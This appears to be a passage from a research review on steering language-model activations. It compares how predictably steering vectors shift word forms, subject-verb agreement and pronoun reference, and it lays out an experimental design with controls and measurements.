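| Measurement | Agreement | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Directional agreement | High if the plural changes "guard" and "farmer" in the same way | High for order of mention, low for particular names |
| Class separation | High, unless nouns start from very different places | High wherever a classifier can read the answer |
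| Linear accessibility | Near zero at the subject, high in late layers just before the verb | Near zero until the model has retrieved the name |

Linear accessibility would probably miss some places where steering could work. After "The author", the next word might be "near", so the output matrix wouldn't necessarily favour "is" or "are" at that point. But interchanges at the subject still change the later verb.

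The measurements give even more clearly conflicting forecasts for reference. Zhou's vectors for moving from one fact in a list to another encode a position, which favours no particular word, so linear accessibility would forecast failure. Directional agreement should be high if, as Zhou argues, the difference between two positions is roughly the same in every list. The vectors usually worked in Qwen, which supports directional agreement. Zhou's own predictor, the spacing of the addresses, is the closest thing so far to a tested forecast for reference, though not for pronouns. Class separation forecast poorly in the one relevant case, the control sentences on which a probe read the answer well but steering changed nothing.

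Template sentences could make several of these scores meaningless. At an opening "No" or "The", the hidden state has only two possible values, one for each class, so neither class varies. Directional agreement is then exactly 1, and d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio are infinite, even if the word has no effect on the model's output. Experimenters need to take the measurements from sentences that vary in everything except the feature of interest.

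Even a well-validated score would forecast only the average effect over a set of sentences. In Braun's comparison of training prompts, different vectors for the same behaviour tended to succeed on the same data sets, but often not on the same individual questions. An average is enough for making a chatbot more cheerful, but an experimenter steering a verb or a pronoun also needs to know which sentences will go wrong, and none of the data-set scores can identify them.

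## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Comparisons between word forms, agreement and reference have so far used results from different models, steering vectors and strengths. A single experiment could hold these fixed and vary only the kind of processing and the distance.

### Three kinds of processing at three distances

Each item would be a minimal pair with a gap that the experimenter fills with 1, 8 or 32 tokens:

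| Processing | First version | Second version | Answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | The card says "banana". […] the picture shows | The card says "apple". […] the picture shows | "a", "an" |
| Agreement | The author […] | The authors […] | "is", "are" |
| Coreference | Ann frightened Bob because […] | Ann feared Bob because […] | "she", "he" |

The same fillers, from "today" to "on the first cold morning of the year", fit all three rows. The fixed words around the gap add the same small number of tokens at every distance. Crossing the three kinds of processing with the three distances gives nine cells.

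Word forms have no natural long-distance version, so the prompt in the first row gives the next word in advance, much as Kim and Lee's translation prompts did.

In the coreference row, the verb determines whom readers expect the reason to be about. They usually expect Ann after "frightened" and Bob after "feared". The man would come first in half of the items, so a vector that merely favours one pronoun would score zero on average.

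Nouns inside the fillers can interfere with agreement. *Learning from Context* (2026) changes the subject in sentences like "The key near the cabinets" and checks whether the preferred verb changes with it. It reports the results by distance and, separately, by the number of intervening nouns. An intervening noun that matches "key" in number conflicts with "keys", so no noun is neutral for both versions, and the experimenter can only balance the interference by using singular and plural nouns equally often.

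### Vectors of equal length

The models should be large enough to do all three tasks. For example, the smallest Qwen3 models that Hanna and Ameisen tested always used "a", so steering them towards "an" would test a distinction between the two articles that they don't normally make.

In each cell, the experimenter would use 400 pairs to compute a difference-in-means vector at the last token before the answer, add it at that token only, and test it on 400 other pairs. The experimenter would steer each version in a pair towards the other and report the two directions separately, because Solinsky and Pakhomov found that plural features controlled the verb better than singular ones.

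Every vector would have length 1, and the strength would be a percentage of the median length of the hidden states at that layer. Other studies give a rough idea of the range:

- *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which steered along a direction for truthfulness, found no ordered response to pushes of up to 8.6%.
- *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) puts a push of about 4% at the noise floor and settles on about 15%.

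Neither study was about grammar, so it would be safer to try strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60% than to pick one. Testing both versions of 400 pairs in each of nine cells at all seven strengths would take 50,400 short runs per layer and model.

Giving steering vectors equal length doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a change of grammatical number normally moves the hidden state by 5% of its length and a change of referent moves it by 20%, a push of 10% is twice the natural change for number and half the natural change for referent. Researchers should therefore also report results in units of the natural change, which is how *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) sets its strengths. They may need to test strengths well above the natural change, because the vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were so long.

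*Steering the Language Axis* also compares each vector with random vectors of the same length. That control detects general disruption but may be too easy to pass. Shih and colleagues found that only the intended vector worked well in Llama, but several other structured directions of the same size also had an effect in Qwen. A stricter control is to steer coreference with the vector for number, and agreement with the vector for coreference. Boguraev and colleagues ran this kind of check with interchanges.

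### What to measure

For sentence i, let Δ_i(α) be the change in the logit difference between the two answers, counted as positive if it goes the intended way. Four measurements would cover the senses of "predictable" that matter here:

- The slope of the best-fit line for Δ_i against α, and the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The fit needs to be separate for weak and strong pushes, because one line through all of them can hide a bend.
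- The share of sentences in which Δ_i is negative. An average of +1 could mean that every sentence moved by 1, or that three quarters moved by 2 and the rest by −2.
- The error of the first-order forecast, Σ_i |Δ_i(α) − α g_i·v| / Σ_i |Δ_i(α)|, where g_i is the gradient for the unsteered sentence. Dividing by the total effect stops a few sentences with tiny effects from dominating.
- The rise in the model's loss on unrelated text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that this should grow as α² for weak pushes, so a value at one strength says little about another.

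Steering's side effects within the test sentence also matter. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) moves a hidden state by increasing amounts, from 1% to 100% of its length, and finds the first step at which the preferred word changes. It then measures how much the other words' scores have changed, and counts the flip as clean if that change is below 0.1 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Counting clean flips for different word pairs would show whether changing "she" to "he" disrupts the other words' scores more than changing "is" to "are".

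### A test for each explanation

Suppose coreference turns out to be harder to steer than the other two. The explanations then predict different results when the experimenter changes one thing about the intervention:

| Explanation | Change to the intervention | Coreference | Word forms and agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | Lengthen the gap from 1 to 32 tokens | Effect falls | Effect falls equally fast |
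| Several directions | Copy 2, 4, 8 or 16 coordinates from the paired sentence | Effect rises well above that of one coordinate | One coordinate is nearly enough |
| Several positions | Also steer the tokens between the deciding word and the answer | Effect rises | Little change, except where other words also mark number |
| Response curvature | Compare weak and strong pushes | Proportional at first, then flattens or reverses | Proportional over a wider range |
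| Routing | Freeze the attention weights | Effect disappears at every strength | Effect remains |
| Late readout | Repeat the experiment at every layer | No effect where a classifier can first read the answer, but an effect several layers later | Effect starts about where the classifier succeeds |

A test for several directions has to vary the amount along each one with the sentence, because adding several fixed vectors is the same as adding one. The experimenter could find the directions in which paired hidden states differ most, which requires no training, and copy the paired sentence's coordinates along the first direction, then the first two, and so on. If copying one coordinate works much better than adding a fixed vector, one direction was enough and only the amount needed varied between sentences. If the effect appears only with four or eight coordinates, the direction varied too.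 Repeating the test with random subspaces of the same size would show how much of the gain comes from copying more of the state.

Long-range information can take up only one or two dimensions. In a separate experiment, Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited the model's record of the current state. The model computed the next state from the edited value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. Editing one direction was enough for the full effect in the first version, and the second version required two.

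Steering more positions is a bigger intervention, so it too needs a comparison with random vectors at the same tokens. Each position needs its own steering vector, computed as the difference in mean activations at that position. For coreference, the vector should have opposite signs at the two names.

To test the routing explanation, the experimenter would freeze the attention weights during steering, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal. Freezing leaves each attention link in place and only stops the steering vector from changing it. Removing a link instead tests whether the task needs it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to choose a verb that agrees with a subject up to three phrases back. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training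 runs. Agreement clearly needs that link, but steering agreement may not require changing it, so blocking links would make agreement look like a routing problem too.

The freeze should cover all attention heads. In one version of the state-tracking task, cutting a single attention link removed 94% of the effect of the edit, but in the other no single component accounted for more than 24%. The freeze should also be tested at every steering strength, because Luo and colleagues found that stronger steering diverts more attention. The method for finding the vector may matter less. Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of refusal vector and found that the important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, even though the vectors' cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42.

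The test for late readout is based on a result from Lu and colleagues, who could restore the right answer only about ten layers after it could be decoded with a probe. But steering sometimes works best in early layers. The function vectors that Nadaf tested worked best in layers 2 to 8, while the answers could be decoded with the output matrix only from about layer 28. An experiment restricted to the layers after the probe's best one would have missed these early layers.

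### Telling routing from curvature

Routing and curvature are the hardest pair to separate, because attention itself produces curvature. Suppose the experiment gave these average shifts in the logit difference at a gap of 8 tokens. The numbers are invented, and the last two rows are alternative results for coreference.

| | Push of 1% | 4% | 15% | 15%, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
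| Agreement | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Coreference, result A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Coreference, result B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In result A, a push of 1% shifts coreference by 0.1, so the first-order forecast for a push of 15% is 1.5. The actual shift is 1.4, an error of 7%. For the word form, the forecast is 3.0 and the actual shift is 2.7, an error of 11%. Coreference shifts about half as much as the word form, but its forecast is slightly more accurate, so curvature can't explain the weaker response. Freezing attention removes 93% of the effect on coreference, compared with 4% for the word form and 8% for agreement, which would be strong evidence for routing.

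Result B would favour curvature. Coreference starts with the same slope as the others, so the forecast for 15% is again 3.0, but the actual shift is only 0.8. The forecast is wrong by 275% of the effect, while freezing attention removes only 13%.

A third possibility is that the response is nonlinear and that freezing attention removes both the nonlinearity and most of the effect. The two explanations would then amount to the same mechanism, in which the attention softmax has moved nearly all its weight from one person to the other.

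Result A leads to two more predictions. Copying only the attention weights from the steered run into an unsteered one should again produce a shift close to 1.4. The vector should also have the least effect in sentences where the relevant heads strongly favor the original person before steering. If both predictions failed, it would be worth checking whether freezing had disturbed the model in some other way.

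### Confounds and controls

- The model may simply be better at one task than another. Across Nadaf's 12 tasks, accuracy without steering correlated with steering success at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. The experimenter should keep only items that the model gets right at all three distances, and compare sentences with similar starting logit differences. Filtering each distance separately would leave only the easiest sentences at 32 tokens.
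- Some answers are more common than others. A model that favours "a" needs a bigger push towards "an" than back. Separate results for each direction expose this, and applying the vector to a sentence with no deciding word, such as "The picture shows", gives a baseline to subtract.
- A vector can favour the output word directly. For articles and verbs, the experimenter can calculate the part of the effect that goes straight to the output matrix and report what remains. For coreference, a follow-up with two people of the same gender is stricter. After "Ann feared Sue because she was violent", the model should complete both "The violent one was" and "The other one was". A vector that merely favours "Sue" can't get both right.
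- Trained directions can be too powerful. The main results should use difference in means, with distributed alignment search (DAS) only as an upper limit and only alongside the arbitrary answers that Arora and colleagues used as a control.
- There may be too few items. The 48 sentences that Lu and colleagues wrote gave 95% confidence intervals between 23 and 42 percentage points wide. With 400 independent sentences, the interval for a share is at most 10 points wide. Sentences with the same verb aren't independent, so the experimenter should calculate the intervals over verbs and test on verbs that played no part in finding the vector.
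- With many layers and strengths to choose from, something will usually look good. The choice belongs on separate data, and the predictions should be public before the first run. Nadaf predicted in advance that steering would make models capitalise a word at most 5% of the time, but the rate was 41% to 87% in the Llama and Gemma models.

The follow-up questions are modeled on the state-tracking experiment, in which Shih and colleagues kept the edited state the same and changed the next move. The model's answer changed to match. This is much better evidence of a changed state than a single changed answer, because a vector that promotes a particular answer would promote it after either move.

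### Parts of the design that researchers have already run

*Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026) comes closest. Shu studied binding and agreement in the same three small models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B), with vectors of equal length. In the binding prompts, Lina might be red and Niko blue, and the question is about one of them. Shu measured whether changing Lina's colour shifts the model's internal state in the same direction whatever colour Niko is. At a middle layer, the cosine similarity between the shifts measured under two different colours for Niko was −0.38, −0.82 and −0.60 in the three models. For one of the number features in the agreement sentences, the same comparison gave 0.98, 0.79 and 0.70.

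This counts against using a fixed vector for Lina's colour. If the two changes are equally long and have a cosine of −0.82, they mostly cancel out, and their average is only 30% as long as either of them. With a cosine of 0.79, the average is 95% as long. The negative cosines arise because the state at that point mainly represents whether the two colours match. A vector for order of mention might not have this problem, so the result doesn't contradict the successes of Feng and Steinhardt or of Zhou.

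Shu also increased the strength of such edits from 0.1 to 0.25 and found that the response in later activations grew by the expected factor of 2.5, to within 0.1%, so it was almost exactly linear at these small strengths. The effect on the answer still differed between prompts. In Qwen, the same vector for the match between the colours, at the same strength, raised the preference for the right person's colour by 0.0030 logits in a prompt whose answers were "orange" and "purple", but lowered it by 0.0022 in one whose answers were "red" and "blue". In Llama, the edit raised the preference in both prompts.

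These effects are tiny, though their confidence intervals exclude zero. Shu also added the vector when the two colours matched and subtracted it when they differed, so the intervention wasn't quite constant. Even so, response curvature doesn't easily explain the reversal, which is consistent with later layers responding differently to the same vector in different prompts. Shu traced part of the effect to late attention layers by resetting their outputs to the unedited values. This resets both which tokens the layers attend to and what they copy from them, so it can't separate routing from the value path.

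Other studies cover single cells or pairs of them:

| Study | Word form | Agreement | Reference | Distance varied | Fixed push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Lee | Yes | No | No | No | No, they set the coordinate to chosen values |
| Shu | No | Yes | Binding | No | Nearly, but the sign depends on the facts |
| Boguraev and colleagues | No | Yes | Pronoun gender, with one person | No | No, interchange |
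| Lu and colleagues | No | No | Control | No | Nearly, but the sign depends on the right answer |
| Sharma and colleagues | No | Yes, in two-layer models | No | 0 to 3 phrases | No, they blocked attention |
| *Learning from Context* | No | Yes | No | Yes | No, it changes the noun |

Kim and Lee measured a detailed response curve for the word-form cell at 30 settings, though in probabilities rather than logits. The settings extend below the average for "a" words and above the average for "an" words, in each case by half the distance between the two averages. Boguraev and colleagues come closest to varying only the construction, with one method, four models and 100 test pairs per task. Their models also scored at least 90% on the tasks for 115 of 128 templates.

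Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied distance for binding but replaced whole hidden states. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured the first-order error for agreement and for choosing a name, but only for changes to single neurons. The biggest gap is that nobody seems to have combined the attention test with a fixed vector for any of the three kinds of processing. If computing time is limited, the best first experiment would test agreement and coreference at a gap of 8 tokens, with and without frozen attention, because only the routing explanation predicts a large difference there.
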